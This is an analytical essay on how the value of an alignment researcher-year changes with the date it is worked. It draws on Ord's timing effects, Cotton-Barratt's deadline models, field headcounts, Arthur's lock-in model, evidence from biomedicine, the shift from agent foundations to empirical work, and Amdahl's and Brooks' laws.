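# How the value of an alignment researcher-year depends on when it is worked

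## What a researcher-year is and what it would mean for two to count the same

AI alignment research is the study of how to build AI systems that pursue what people intend, including systems more capable than their makers. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, a profile by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, describes the worry behind much of this work, which is that people will probably build AI systems with long-term goals, that these systems may be inclined to seek power, and that without enough safeguards they could permanently disempower humanity. "AI safety" is a broader term that usually includes policy and governance, though people who count the field's members often use the two terms interchangeably.

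A researcher-year is one person working full time on research for one year. In the mid-2010s perhaps thirty people worked on alignment, and today the number is somewhere between several hundred and a few thousand. Given that growth, one might value an early year of research by the later work it led to. Suppose someone worked on alignment for one year in 2012, and their papers, talks and teaching drew in people who went on to work ten researcher-years that nobody would otherwise have worked. By this reasoning, the year in 2012 had ten times the effect it seemed to have at the time.

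People also reason this way about current careers. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a staff member of the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, argues that many recent hires at large safety organisations could do more good by founding organisations that bring other people into the field, or by joining such organisations early. One reason it gives is "the multiplier effect".

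But ten later years make a multiplier of ten only if each of them is worth as much as the early one.

### Counting at par

The marginal value of a researcher-year worked at date t, written v(t), is what one more such year adds, given all the work already being done. Value here means something like a reduction in the chance of an AI catastrophe. Nobody can measure that directly, so it is more useful to compare two dates by a ratio, in which the units cancel. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) also does this to avoid pricing existential risk against ordinary goods. The ratio v(early)/v(late) is the exchange rate, the number of later researcher-years worth as much as one early researcher-year. At a rate of one, the two are fungible, meaning that swapping one for the other doesn't change the total value. At a rate of one fifth, one later year is worth five early ones.

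The apparent multiplier is the plain count of later years credited to one early year, ten in the example. The net multiplier weights each of those years by its actual value. If the later years are all worth the same, then

net multiplier = apparent multiplier ÷ exchange rate

so ten credited years come to a net multiplier of two at a rate of five, and of fifty at a rate of one fifth. If the later years differ among themselves, the net multiplier is the sum of their separate values divided by v(early). Some of the terms can be negative. A recruit who comes for alignment and ends up making AI systems more powerful may subtract from the total, and with enough such recruits a large apparent multiplier goes with a net multiplier below zero.

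The value of the early year, v(early), must not include the work of the people it brought into the field. If it did, those recruits would be counted on both sides of the division, and the net multiplier could never rise above one, however many there were. So v(early) covers the early research itself and any influence it had on what later researchers chose to work on, while the recruits are counted in the apparent multiplier. That count must include only people who would not have joined the field anyway. If a teacher, a fellowship and a blogger all claim the same recruit, adding up their claims counts that person three times.

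Two researcher-years can differ in value because different people work them, because those people do different tasks, or because the same person doing the same task accomplishes more at one date than at another. For example, an established theorist might have spent 2014 writing about how a hypothetical self-improving AI could go wrong, and a recent graduate might have spent 2025 running experiments on a language model. If the theorist's year turns out to be worth five of the graduate's, the reason may be unrelated to the date. The theorist may have been better at research, or stating a problem well may be worth more than an average experiment in either year.

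Which of these differences matters depends on the question. A funder deciding whether to spend now or in ten years needs the effect of the date alone. Someone adding up what the early researchers achieved needs the whole difference, because those researchers' ability and choice of work also affected what they achieved.

The assumption that two researcher-years count the same usually goes unstated, but Stephen McAleese's *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) argues for something close to it. McAleese fitted Lotka's law to posts on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for technical researchers. Under this law, the number of people who produce X articles is C/Xⁿ, where C is the number who produce one. With C at 80 and n at 2.3, about 80 people write one post, 16 write two and 6 write three. If C doubles, each of these groups doubles, and so does total output.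 On this account, a field's productivity rises linearly with its headcount.

The conclusion follows directly from doubling C while holding n fixed. Doing so assumes that newcomers have the same mix of prolific and unprolific people as existing researchers, which is much of what a sceptic about par would dispute. McAleese also cautions that more posts need not mean faster progress, and that extra people help most when a problem splits into parts they can work on in parallel.

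### Ord's five effects

The standard case against treating all dates alike comes from a short essay the philosopher Toby Ord wrote in July 2014, *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*. The essay covers every threat that could end or permanently ruin humanity's future, with AI as the main example. Of the five effects Ord describes, one favours later work and four favour earlier work.

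Nearsightedness is the one effect that favours waiting. Ord imagines a researcher who spends a decade on making self-improving AI safer. It may later emerge that AI was not the most serious risk, or that self-improvement was not the part of AI that mattered. Perhaps mainstream AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or regulation would have worked better. The researcher did nothing foolish in any of these cases, but someone who started later, when the threat was closer and clearer, would have wasted less effort. So, other things being equal, a unit of work is worth more the later it is done.

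Course setting, by contrast, is more valuable early, because if a field is heading in a poor direction, more of its effort can still be redirected. Ord's example is a movement that trains specialists in one particular risk when it should be building up people and money that it could direct at any risk.

Ord uses "self-improvement" to mean a lasting gain in someone's capacities that takes little to maintain. A degree is worth more at twenty than at fifty because there are more years left to use it. Likewise, an organisation benefits more from becoming more efficient, or less likely to collapse, the earlier it does so.

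Growth means using labour now to get more labour later. Money in the stock market might buy twice as much labour after two or three decades. Recruiting people, some of whom recruit others, can yield far more for a while, and Ord thinks an early hour of it "could very well produce a hundred extra hours". That hundred is an apparent multiplier in the sense above. Growth levels off once a movement has reached the people who were easiest to interest, and Ord suggests that early recruiting then looks more like self-improvement, a one-time step up to a higher level. His example is an organisation that goes from raising $10,000 a year to $1,000,000 a year and stays there.

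The last factor is serial depth. Some work has to be done in order, like building the storeys of a skyscraper, and hiring more people cannot make up for a late start. Ord is least sure of this factor. The business examples he knows of involve delays of a couple of years at most, which would not justify starting decades ahead.

He roughly estimates that specific research done in 2014 could plausibly have had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. Labour spent on growth, or on finding a better direction, could plausibly produce ten times as much value.

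Ord does not say what the factor of ten for direction-setting is relative to, and the exchange rate between early and later years depends heavily on it. Suppose a year of direct research was worth one unit in 2014 and a year of the same research done later is worth ten. If a year of direction-setting in 2014 was worth ten times a year of direct research in 2014, it equals a year of the later research, and the exchange rate is about one. If it was worth ten times the *later* year, the exchange rate is ten. For an early researcher who did only direct research, the rate is a tenth. Ten credited years therefore amount to a net multiplier of a hundred, ten or one, depending on what the early researcher was doing and how one reads Ord's sentence. Ord offers the figures as plausible magnitudes, without supporting data, and ends by asking for quantitative models.

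Ord advised at the time putting more of the next decade's effort into course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leaving more of the research on specific risks for the decades after that. He cautioned that a movement that grows too fast may take in more noise than signal, drift from its core values or become more likely to collapse, and he would weigh those risks against the benefit of having more people sooner. He also thought some early research was needed anyway. It can show whether a risk is credible, and it can win academic respectability and so attract far more researchers. A movement with nothing concrete to show also finds it hard to keep its members or raise money. In each of these cases, Ord says, the early research is justified by its effects on direction, capacity and growth. On this view, a 2014 paper could do almost nothing to solve a problem and still lead dozens of people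 to join.

In 2026, twelve years after the Global Priorities Project essay was published, an editor of the Effective Altruism Forum featured the forum's copy again. The editor asked whether the movement had allocated the decade's resources correctly, or should have put more into funding, power, general expertise and the size and cohesion of the community. The few replies leaned towards more growth. One commenter thought that talent and resources had several times been drawn away from good "growth engines". These were impressions, and nobody tried to measure what the alternative would have yielded.

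### An uncertain deadline

Ord's reasoning depends on having decades left to prepare. He cited a survey of 174 experts whose median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the most prominent researchers, which left 25 to 35 years. Cotton-Barratt replied the following year that nobody knows the deadline, and that this uncertainty is a reason to do more direct research early. Only people already at work can do anything about a risk that arrives soon, whereas plenty of others will be available to work on one that arrives late.

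The argument comes with a model. Suppose we are so ignorant of a problem's difficulty that our guesses span several orders of magnitude. Then each doubling of the total effort buys roughly the same increase in the chance of solving it, so the chance rises with the logarithm of the total, and one extra unit of work adds an amount proportional to 1/r, where r is everything that anyone will have put in before the deadline. Let S be the problem of making AI safe if it comes within twenty years of 2015, and L the same problem if it comes in the fifty years after that. Let p be the probability of facing each problem and n the relevance of work done on it now, which is where nearsightedness enters. The value of an extra unit of work on S relative to L is

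v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute guessed the three ratios. Their median guesses were that AI was 0.22 times as likely to come soon as late, that work on the soon case was somewhat better aimed, by a factor of 1.5, and that 10 times as much effort would eventually go into the late case. Multiplying the three gives 3.3 in favour of working on the soon case. This result depends heavily on the guesses. Those for the last ratio alone ran from 1.4 to 30, which moves the result from about a half to about ten.

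A second model assumes that work leads to more work, so that raising the total done so far by 1% keeps it 1% higher from then on. The comparison then depends on how much work each problem has already received. With a median guess of 3 for the ratio between those amounts, the result is 0.66, which makes the late case about one and a half times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models.

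Opinion about the deadline has since moved. Qureshi (2026), in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, written for 80,000 Hours, calls it surprisingly plausible, though far from guaranteed, that AI able to compete with people at almost all cognitive tasks will arrive within the next decade. Most of that decade falls within the period that Cotton-Barratt called soon. If we replace 0.22 with even odds and keep the other guesses, the models give 15 and 3, both now in favour of the soon case. If even odds are nearer the truth, direct research in the mid-2010s was more valuable than Ord's advice implied, provided it was aimed at the kind of AI that was coming.

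In the first model, r is the total by the deadline, regardless of when the work is done, so a year from 2015 and a year from 2025 add the same amount if both count toward it. This contradicts the intuition, which people often have about small fields, that a year worked in 2015 must have counted for more because so few others were working. Any advantage of the early year has to come from being in time for an early deadline, influencing later work, or starting something that takes many years to finish.

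### How many researcher-years there have been

For his 2022 count, McAleese went through organisations one by one, using staff pages, publications, LinkedIn and answers from people who worked there. He estimated 277 technical and 86 non-technical full-time equivalents (two half-time people make one), which he rounded up to 300 and 100. The range for the combined total was 140 to 761. The earlier figures he collected for technical work were about 30 people in 2017 and about 50 in 2020.

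McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) repeated the exercise and found about 600 technical and 500 non-technical full-time equivalents, 1,100 in all. In February 2026 Qureshi judged that 1,100 might well be too low because it covered only organisations that brand themselves as working on AI safety. Qureshi put the number of people focused on the most important risks from advanced AI at "a few thousand". The higher figure reflects a broader definition much more than hiring in the months between the two estimates.

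Most of the disagreement between counts has causes of this sort. An academic whose group studies the same questions under another name does not appear on a list of safety organisations. Company staff are hard to count from outside. McAleese inferred the figures of 30 for Google DeepMind and 40 for Anthropic largely from published agendas and papers, and accepted that they might leave out many employees who work on safety some of the time. One reader estimated that DeepMind's team had more than 40 people. Another noticed that each new version of the data had raised the figures for past years, and estimated from this that the current count might be 50 to 100% too low. Other errors make the counts too high. Readers of the 2022 count pointed out that it included policy researchers who did not work on AI safety, and McAleese removed several entries.

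The published growth rates need even more care. McAleese's 2022 model had the number of technical researchers growing by 28% a year and the 2025 model by 21%, but the difference probably reflects a change in assumptions rather than a slowdown. The 2022 model assumed that each organisation grew steadily from nothing to its present size. The 2025 model gave each organisation its present size from the day it was founded, so that DeepMind had 30 safety researchers in 2010. This inflates the numbers for the early years and lowers the growth rate. A reader recalled at most 30 people doing such research in 2015, and McAleese agreed that the model's figure of about 50 was too high.

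If the field grew at a steady rate from 30 people in 2015 to 600 in 2025, it grew about 35% a year. Over the whole period it worked about 2,200 technical researcher-years, about three fifths of them in the last three years and just over 1% in 2015. If all those years count the same, the direct research of everyone in the field in 2015 equals what the field of 2025 does in under three weeks. Anyone who thinks the work of 2015 mattered more than that is either crediting it with bringing in the people who came later or already counting a researcher-year from 2015 as worth well over one from 2025.

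## How the first researchers set a field's direction

A year of research in 2015 could be worth many later years if it changed what later researchers worked on, which Ord calls course setting. The first people in a field do this mostly through ordinary work, by deciding which problems the field has and writing the texts that newcomers read first. In alignment, many of those texts came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) about 25 years ago. He wrote about the danger of an AI that repeatedly improves itself, as well as a very long piece of Harry Potter fan fiction. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, many of today's most prominent researchers credit these writings with helping them decide to join the field. They therefore arrived with a particular account of the problem already in mind.

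Early researchers also train and hire people, and they find it easiest to hire people they know. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently been choosing a new team, told the publication Transformer that a stranger's application means extra vetting, whereas with someone he already knows "it's just so much easier". Funders new to a subject have a similar difficulty, so they ask people who already work in it. When the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, the foundation's technical advisers included two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano.

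Newcomers then mostly choose among the agendas they find. An agenda consists of a problem, a way of attacking it and a standard for progress. An established agenda comes with supervisors, salaries and readers, which a new one usually lacks. Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer what happens inside a neural network, grew partly for this reason. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher, and Sarah Wiegreffe explained in 2024 why academics were taking it up: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." Some of those students will later supervise others, and the papers they write make the next grant easier to justify.

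### Publishing, review and what counts as progress

The field's early members also built their own ways of judging which work was good. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says most academics saw alignment as "very fringe" until quite recently. Academic publishing was also slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier is "like three years in the rest of the world". So researchers put their papers on preprint servers, and some publish mainly or at least initially on LessWrong, a community forum. The more selective Alignment Forum does not admit people simply because they work in alignment; they must earn existing members' trust, for instance by posting good alignment work on LessWrong.

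Krueger wrote in 2023 that safety researchers outside academia tend to give three reasons for not publishing in machine-learning venues: everyone they want to talk to already works with them, they don't know how to write such papers, and they are busy with other things. The first reason matters most for the field's direction, because someone whose whole audience is colleagues will hear mainly from people who already accept the same agenda.

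Discussion on the forums is quick, detailed and usually in good faith, but critics think the arrangement also lets a few ideas dominate. Researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability ignore the mainstream literature and rediscover old methods. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leadership and of grantmakers associated with the company. Another group of researchers compared studies of "scheming" AI with the ape-language research of fifty years ago and warned that a small, close-knit community can read too much into the behaviour it is looking for.

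AI companies also filter what their researchers publish. A former OpenAI employee said that policy, communications and legal staff checked drafts for unflattering implications, and that people avoid projects they expect to have trouble publishing. These accounts come from interviews, and most concern the past few years. They show that insiders have considerable control over what gets attention, but not how much of the field's direction dates from its founders. Insiders' control is also incomplete, since Google DeepMind has pulled back from some of its mechanistic interpretability work despite the enthusiasm for it.

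Even within the field, researchers differ on what counts as progress. A theorist may count a new concept or theorem, but see no new understanding in a better-behaved chatbot. One of the most senior alignment researchers at Anthropic told Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, that the best way to track the company's progress on alignment was to use its model Claude and see how aligned it was. By that standard, a theorem about idealised agents doesn't count as progress until it improves a product.

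Joining mainstream academia would have brought a different bias. Ngo points out that most theory of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, long dealt with problems so simple that the program could list every situation in a table. Theorists could prove results about these problems, and the proofs were publishable.

### Arthur's model of lock-in

An early choice of direction may last even though newcomers could drop a poor agenda once they notice a better one. The economist W. Brian Arthur worked out conditions under which this happens in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). He imagined two technologies, each of which improves as more people adopt it. People arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose whichever benefits them more at that moment. Half naturally prefer one technology and half the other.

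The same model works for research agendas if we treat mentors, jobs, shared tools and readers as the gains from adoption. Suppose that each existing member of an agenda adds one unit to what a newcomer gets from joining it, and that the payoffs are as follows.

| | Payoff from agenda A | Payoff from agenda B |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomers who prefer A | 13 + members of A | 8 + members of B |
| Newcomers who prefer B | 8 + members of A | 10 + members of B |

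B is the inferior agenda, because the average payoff would be 10.5 plus the number of members if everybody joined A, but 9 plus that number if everybody joined B.

The first few newcomers follow their own preferences. Someone who prefers B loses only two units by joining A, so they do better in A once it leads by three members. Someone who prefers A loses five units by joining B, so they do better in B once it leads by six. In general, the lead must exceed a threshold equal to the strength of the preference divided by what each extra member adds. Past either threshold, the field is locked in: every newcomer joins the leader regardless of preference, and the lead can only grow.

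Before that point the lead goes up or down by one with equal probability, like a gambler's winnings on a series of coin tosses. A standard result about such games gives the probability that A gets three ahead before B gets six ahead:

6 ÷ (3 + 6) = 2/3

So the inferior agenda takes the whole field one time in three. On average the matter is settled after 18 people have joined.

Suppose the field's three founders all chose B. A then has to gain six members on B to lock in, while B has to gain only three on A, so B's chance of winning rises to two thirds. Each founder added one ninth to that chance. Any extra person who joins B before lock-in also adds one ninth, but joining afterwards has no effect. In this model, an early researcher can therefore have more influence than any later one, and can use it to make things worse.

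Arthur also described a case in which the inferior option wins without any luck. Everyone has the same preferences, and option A gives each adopter 10 units plus 0.1 for each previous adopter, while B gives 4 plus 0.3. The first person takes A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and nobody ever tries B. If everyone had chosen B instead, the thirty-first adopter would have received as much as under A, and everyone after that would have received more. Over the first hundred people, B would have yielded 1,885 units, compared with 1,495 for A. Someone who worries about alignment's direction might have this kind of case in mind, in which an agenda that gives a few people quick results draws in everyone, and a slower one never gets enough researchers for anyone to learn what it could do.

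The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected in 1995 that people can often see such a trap coming. Puffert's *Path dependence* explains their argument that the supplier of B could sell below cost at first and recover the money later. Similarly, a foundation could pay people in a research field to start on the slower agenda. Supporters of Arthur's view reply that the interesting cases are those in which nobody knows the later payoffs, as is usually true of early research.

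Liebowitz and Margolis also disputed the best-known example of an inferior technology winning, the QWERTY keyboard. QWERTY's critics had relied on dubious experiments, and the ergonomic studies that Liebowitz and Margolis cite give the Dvorak layout an advantage of 2 to 6% at most. It is much harder to show that a research agenda was a mistake than that a keyboard was, because nobody has seen what the neglected agenda would have produced with hundreds of people working on it.

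Lock-in also depends on an option's benefits continuing to rise as more people adopt it. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, an earlier version of the model, Arthur (1983) showed that if the benefits fall with adoption, people drift back to the rival and both options survive. Both can also survive if the benefits level off. A popular research agenda offers newcomers more mentors but fewer easy questions, so its benefits rise in some ways and fall in others. Arthur argued that where lock-in does occur, a small subsidy to the losing option has no effect and a large one can drive out the leader. A funder that wanted both to survive would find it hard to choose the right amount.

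### Evidence from biomedicine

Economists have measured how much leading scientists influence their subfields by studying what happens when they die. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied 12,935 elite life scientists, 452 of whom died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at a median age of 61. They used an algorithm that groups papers by content to identify 3,076 narrow subfields in which those 452 had recently published. They then compared these with 31,142 similar subfields of scientists who were still alive, to separate the effect of a death from changes happening in biomedicine anyway.

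After a star's death, the number of papers by former co-authors fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison subfields. Papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%, which made up for the loss within five years. Most of the extra papers came from outsiders, people who had published little or nothing in the subfield while the star was alive. They worked on the subfield's mainstream topics, but they drew on more recent research and mostly did not build on the star's work. They also wrote a disproportionate number of important papers. The number of non-collaborators' papers in the most-cited 1% of all papers rose by about 38%, while the number of their little-cited papers hardly changed.

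Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders stayed away because they were reluctant to challenge a leading figure. The stars do not seem to have kept them out by controlling money, since only three of the 452 sat on panels that assess grant applications in the five years before their deaths. After a star died, fewer outsiders came in where the surviving collaborators had influence over grants or journals, or formed a tight-knit group, though these comparisons show only correlations. In the abstract of a working-paper version, Azoulay and colleagues concluded that star scientists tend to hold on to their position "a bit too long".

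An increase of 8.6% is a much weaker effect than in Arthur's model, where the losing option gets nothing. Most outsiders who published in these subfields would have done so anyway, and the newcomers shifted the direction of research without overturning earlier work. The economists also warn against applying their results to sciences that are organised differently. Biomedicine has thousands of small subfields and a large public funder, whereas alignment is one small field that depends on a few donors, many of whom know the researchers socially. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, reported that Coefficient alone had put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. If the study's correlations hold in other fields, leading figures should have more influence in alignment than in biomedicine, but these correlations are the weaker part of the study.

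People also stay on a topic because it is hard to leave. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, studied which scientists applied when the US National Institutes of Health set aside money for research on a particular topic. More money attracted more applicants, but the topic's similarity to a scientist's past work mattered far more. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top percentile for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

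Myers estimated the cost of switching in a working paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). A funder would have to offer four times as much money, or an extra $1 million a year, to get a scientist to move by one standard deviation, which the abstract calls "a qualitatively small difference". The published abstract omits this figure but describes the switching costs as large. It adds that the benefits of targeted calls may outweigh the extra cost, because the scientists who apply for them are more productive.

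This evidence suggests that people's choice of topic is easiest to influence before they have settled on one, which gives an advantage to those who write the introductory texts and run the training programmes. A fast-growing field also gets frequent chances to change direction, since much of its workforce has not settled yet. Switching may be easier in alignment than in biomedicine, because a researcher with a laptop has less to abandon than one with a laboratory. Ngo, for example, has been a research engineer, a doctoral student in philosophy, a forecaster and a governance researcher since about 2018, and has since taken up mathematical theory.

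### From agent foundations to experiments

MIRI's agenda, agent foundations, is the attempt to work out mathematically what it means for an idealised agent to reason, make decisions and pursue goals. In 2015 Nate Soares of MIRI said its guiding question was what people would still be unable to solve "even if the challenge were far simpler". Researchers hoped that a good enough theory would apply to any sufficiently capable AI, however it was built.

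In *What just happened?*, a series of posts about the past decade of alignment research, Ngo (2026) describes how most of the field changed direction. The change began in the mid-2010s, around when OpenAI started and Open Philanthropy became active. An early step was the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, whose lead author, Amodei, was new to the field and favoured a more empirical approach. Christiano, who had already written several papers on agent foundations, made the fullest public case for the empirical approach.

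Christiano's central idea was "prosaic" AGI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of things people can, and a prosaic version would come from methods much like those already in use, without any fundamental discovery about the nature of intelligence. If AGI arrived that way, researchers could start on alignment straight away. Christiano was arguing with people who thought useful work had to wait until someone knew what powerful AI would look like, and with people who thought nobody could align prosaic AGI. By about 2018, he and others had proposed several ways to supervise systems that do things people cannot easily check. In one, called debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Most of the engineering that followed was on training language models with human feedback, which also made the models more useful as products.

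Meanwhile, Open Philanthropy gave most of its AI safety money to groups other than MIRI. By Ngo's account, its first grant to MIRI, in 2016, was $500,000, and at around the same time it gave ten times as much to a new centre at Berkeley under the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In 2017 it gave $30 million to OpenAI, almost $10 million to university groups, and $3.75 million to MIRI, which was less than a tenth of the foundation's spending on AI safety that year.

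Ngo thinks Open Philanthropy was following prestige. Holden Karnofsky, who led its work on AI, first heard MIRI's arguments in 2007 and later recalled that the most important evidence about MIRI had been its lack of impressive endorsements from relevant experts. Daniel Dewey, who also worked on the foundation's AI grants, wrote in 2017 that agent foundations had "not gained much support among AI researchers" and so would do little to attract new people. This is very close to Arthur's mechanism. The agenda had few researchers, so it got less money and could not recruit many more.

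Ngo regards the result as a loss because he thinks deep scientific theories, such as Newton's mechanics, let people predict things far outside their experience. Engineers who improve today's AI systems step by step may learn little that still holds for a system much more capable than its makers. Ngo considers agent foundations the only subfield that consistently looks for such theories, though some interpretability research might also lead to one. He says the rest of the field "traded off clarity in thinking about AGI for conformity to the ML ontology" (machine learning's stock of concepts), a phrase that *did the alignment community underestimate its power* quotes in reply. Ngo now works on agent foundations and acknowledges that he has a stake in the claim, but he was dismissive of the subfield for his first five years in AI safety.

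### MIRI's mistakes, and deep learning

Wei Dai, a long-standing participant in these debates, answered that MIRI's strategy had been badly mistaken. In the early 2010s MIRI planned to build a self-improving, friendly AI itself, with a small team and possibly one philosopher. Dai argued that if Open Philanthropy had given MIRI more in 2016, the money would have paid for an attempt to do this. Ngo asked for evidence that MIRI still held the plan by then. Dai cited MIRI's statement of the plan from about 2013, the lack of a clear retraction, and what a former employee had told him about recruiting for a serious push towards AGI. Ngo also replied that the plan would at least fail gracefully, because it required solving the theory first.

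The evidence about 2016 is thin, but Dai's point does not depend much on the date. Part of Ngo's case for funding MIRI is that MIRI understood the danger years before anyone with prestige. But an organisation can be right about a danger and still have a poor plan for dealing with it. In the same discussion, one early contributor to agent foundations doubted that the theory had much to do with aligning the AI systems now under development, and called it an extremely enjoyable field of mathematics and philosophy.

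Ngo concedes that the empirical researchers also have the better record of prediction. AI has come much closer to general intelligence without any fundamental discovery about intelligence, as Christiano said it might. Progress has also been much more gradual than Yudkowsky originally expected. But Ngo argues that a correct forecast of how AI would arrive does not show which research will make it safe. Somebody could accept the forecast and still use a theory of intelligence to align the neural networks that companies were going to build anyway. Ngo says Christiano's framework left out that possibility by treating the study of intelligence as an alternative to prosaic alignment.

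That distinction is fair and leaves the case for agent foundations open. But forecasts do matter to the value of research. In Cotton-Barratt's model, early work is valuable in proportion to its relevance to the AI that eventually arrives, and experiments on neural networks were at least on the right kind of system.

Perhaps none of these people made much difference. Machine-learning researchers already preferred engineering to theory, and new graduates had the skills to run experiments. The companies building large models could offer salaries and soon had striking results. One reader of Ngo's posts suggested that capabilities had always been far easier to advance than alignment, in which case no available strategy might have done much better. Another argued that theory often has to come after working machines, as thermodynamics came after the steam engine. A third disputed that example because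 James Watt's steam engine made use of Joseph Black's research on heat.

Ngo accepts that OpenAI's size and prestige might have redirected the field regardless, but argues that its authority on alignment depended on the respected safety people who chose to associate with it. Open Philanthropy's money also mattered more than it seemed to at the time. Donors had pledged $1 billion to OpenAI, so a grant of $30 million looked like 3% of the total. But OpenAI received only about $133 million in donations, so the grant was more than a fifth of its charitable funding. This is good evidence that Open Philanthropy had influence on OpenAI, but much weaker evidence about what alignment researchers would have studied if language models had taken off without the grant.

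### Separating founders from outside causes

*Concrete Problems* and the large grants came in 2016 and 2017, before OpenAI had built its first GPT model, so ChatGPT can't have caused the move to experiments. Deep learning more broadly could still be the cause, because it had already had its early successes by then, and those may have persuaded Amodei, Christiano and the funders alike.

A comparison between groups that faced the same technology is more informative. MIRI continued to work on theory while OpenAI's safety team trained models on human feedback, though both could read the same papers. So leaders can set the direction of their own organisations. Testing whether the same is true of the field would mean comparing newcomers influenced by different senior people. But newcomers usually choose those people, so a simple comparison would mix up a mentor's influence with the newcomer's own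 taste. It would be cleaner to compare applicants who narrowly won a place with a particular mentor with those who narrowly missed one. Groups that suddenly lost a leader or a funder would also make a cleaner comparison, for the same reason that deaths were useful to Azoulay and colleagues.

Much experimental work now tests whether models deceive people, or whether a trained system has goals that differ from the ones its training was meant to instil. A reader of Ngo's posts argued that these topics came more from early theoretical work on AI safety than from machine learning. Ngo also regards the idea that a trained system might have goals of its own as an important early insight. If that is right, the early theorists still influence what researchers study, even though most researchers have dropped the theorists' methods.

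How much credit founders deserve depends heavily on what would have happened without them. Christiano's case for prosaic alignment is probably the best example of early direction-setting that helped, since even Ngo agrees that the prediction behind it was right. Suppose it made every later year of technical research 10% more valuable by getting people to study the kind of AI that was coming. If the field grew steadily, it worked about 2,200 technical researcher-years from 2016 to 2025, so the gain is equivalent to about 220 researcher-years. But if the success of deep learning would have brought everyone to the same view two years later, the gain applies only to the roughly 95 researcher-years worked in 2016 and 2017, and is equivalent to fewer than ten. If Ngo is right that the same shift drew people away from the research most likely to work, the gain is smaller still, and the overall effect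 could be negative.

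## Work that takes years however many people join

Even if the first alignment researchers had influenced nobody, they would still have had the advantage of starting sooner. An early start matters for serial work, in which each step depends on the one before (Ord called this serial depth). Parallel work can be divided among people working at the same time. If a team wants to check 10,000 chatbot answers for signs of deception, twice as many people can do it in about half the time. But if the team has to train a model, study what went wrong and use the findings to design the next model, nobody can start on the next one until the study is finished.

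### Amdahl's law

Most projects mix the two, and even a small serial part limits how much extra people can help. The computer designer Gene Amdahl (1967) made this argument about machines, in response to people who expected to get much faster computers by connecting many processors. About 40% of the instructions that computers executed went on managing data, and this work seemed to be sequential. A machine built for a single purpose might halve it, but Amdahl estimated that the remainder would still limit a parallel computer to between five and seven times the speed of a sequential one.

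Amdahl's paper contains no equations, but Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, gives the argument as a formula. If s is the serial fraction of the work, p is the rest and N is the number of workers, then

speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + p/N)

Suppose a tenth of a project is serial. With 100 workers the speed-up is 1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.009), or 9.2. With 1,000 workers it is 9.9, and it stays below ten however many workers join. If the project would take one person ten years, 100 people could finish it in 13 months, and adding another 900 would save one more month.

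Gustafson thought Amdahl's formula misleading because it assumes that the problem stays the same size. At Sandia National Laboratories, his colleagues ran three physics simulations on a machine with 1,024 processors. The serial part was 0.4 to 0.8% of the work, for which the formula gives speed-ups of roughly 110 to 200, but the actual speed-ups were 1,016 to 1,021. The team had given the machine bigger problems, as people with a faster computer usually do, and the serial part had not grown. By this reasoning, if 1,000 people spend a tenth of a year on serial work and the rest of the year on parallel work, they do what would take one person about 900 years.

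A larger alignment field can likewise test more models and investigate more kinds of failure, so Gustafson's formula suits much of its work. But Amdahl's formula suits a fixed task with a deadline, such as working out how to make a very capable system safe before someone builds it.

### New staff on a late project

Both formulas assume that extra workers don't slow each other down. Fred Brooks, who had managed development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that they do. Experienced staff have to train the newcomers, and everybody has more colleagues to coordinate with. Doubling a team from three people to six raises the number of pairs who may need to coordinate from three to fifteen.

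Brooks imagined three people with a four-month job, or 12 person-months of work. They take two months to finish the part they expected to finish in one. That leaves nine person-months of work and two months to do it in, so their manager adds two people. One of the original three spends the next month training them, so the other two get through only two of the nine person-months. Dividing the job among five people instead of three also wastes some finished work and lengthens the testing. Brooks reckoned that the team would then have substantially more than seven person-months of work left and one month to do it in. He concluded that the product would be just as late as if nobody had joined.

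Whether the product is just as late depends on how far the remaining work exceeds seven person-months. If seven remained, five people would finish in 1.4 months, about two and a half weeks sooner than the original three would have. For the product to be just as late, ten person-months would have to remain. Brooks didn't estimate the extra work, and he admitted to "oversimplifying outrageously" when he stated his law that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later".

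Brooks' law is also hard to test. McConnell (1999), in *Brooks' Law Repealed?*, asked what "later" is compared with. If a project adds staff and finishes in month 16, nobody knows when it would have finished without them, and the original deadline may never have been realistic.

Researchers have more evidence about the productivity of large teams. Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022), in *Big Data = Big Insights?*, studied 201 open-source projects on GitHub. After they accounted for how team members worked together, average output per member was 22 to 30% lower when a team was twice as large. Total output would therefore still rise by 40 to 56%. *Oops!... I did it again* (2025) repeated the main analysis with four software tools and found a negative relationship between team size and productivity with each.

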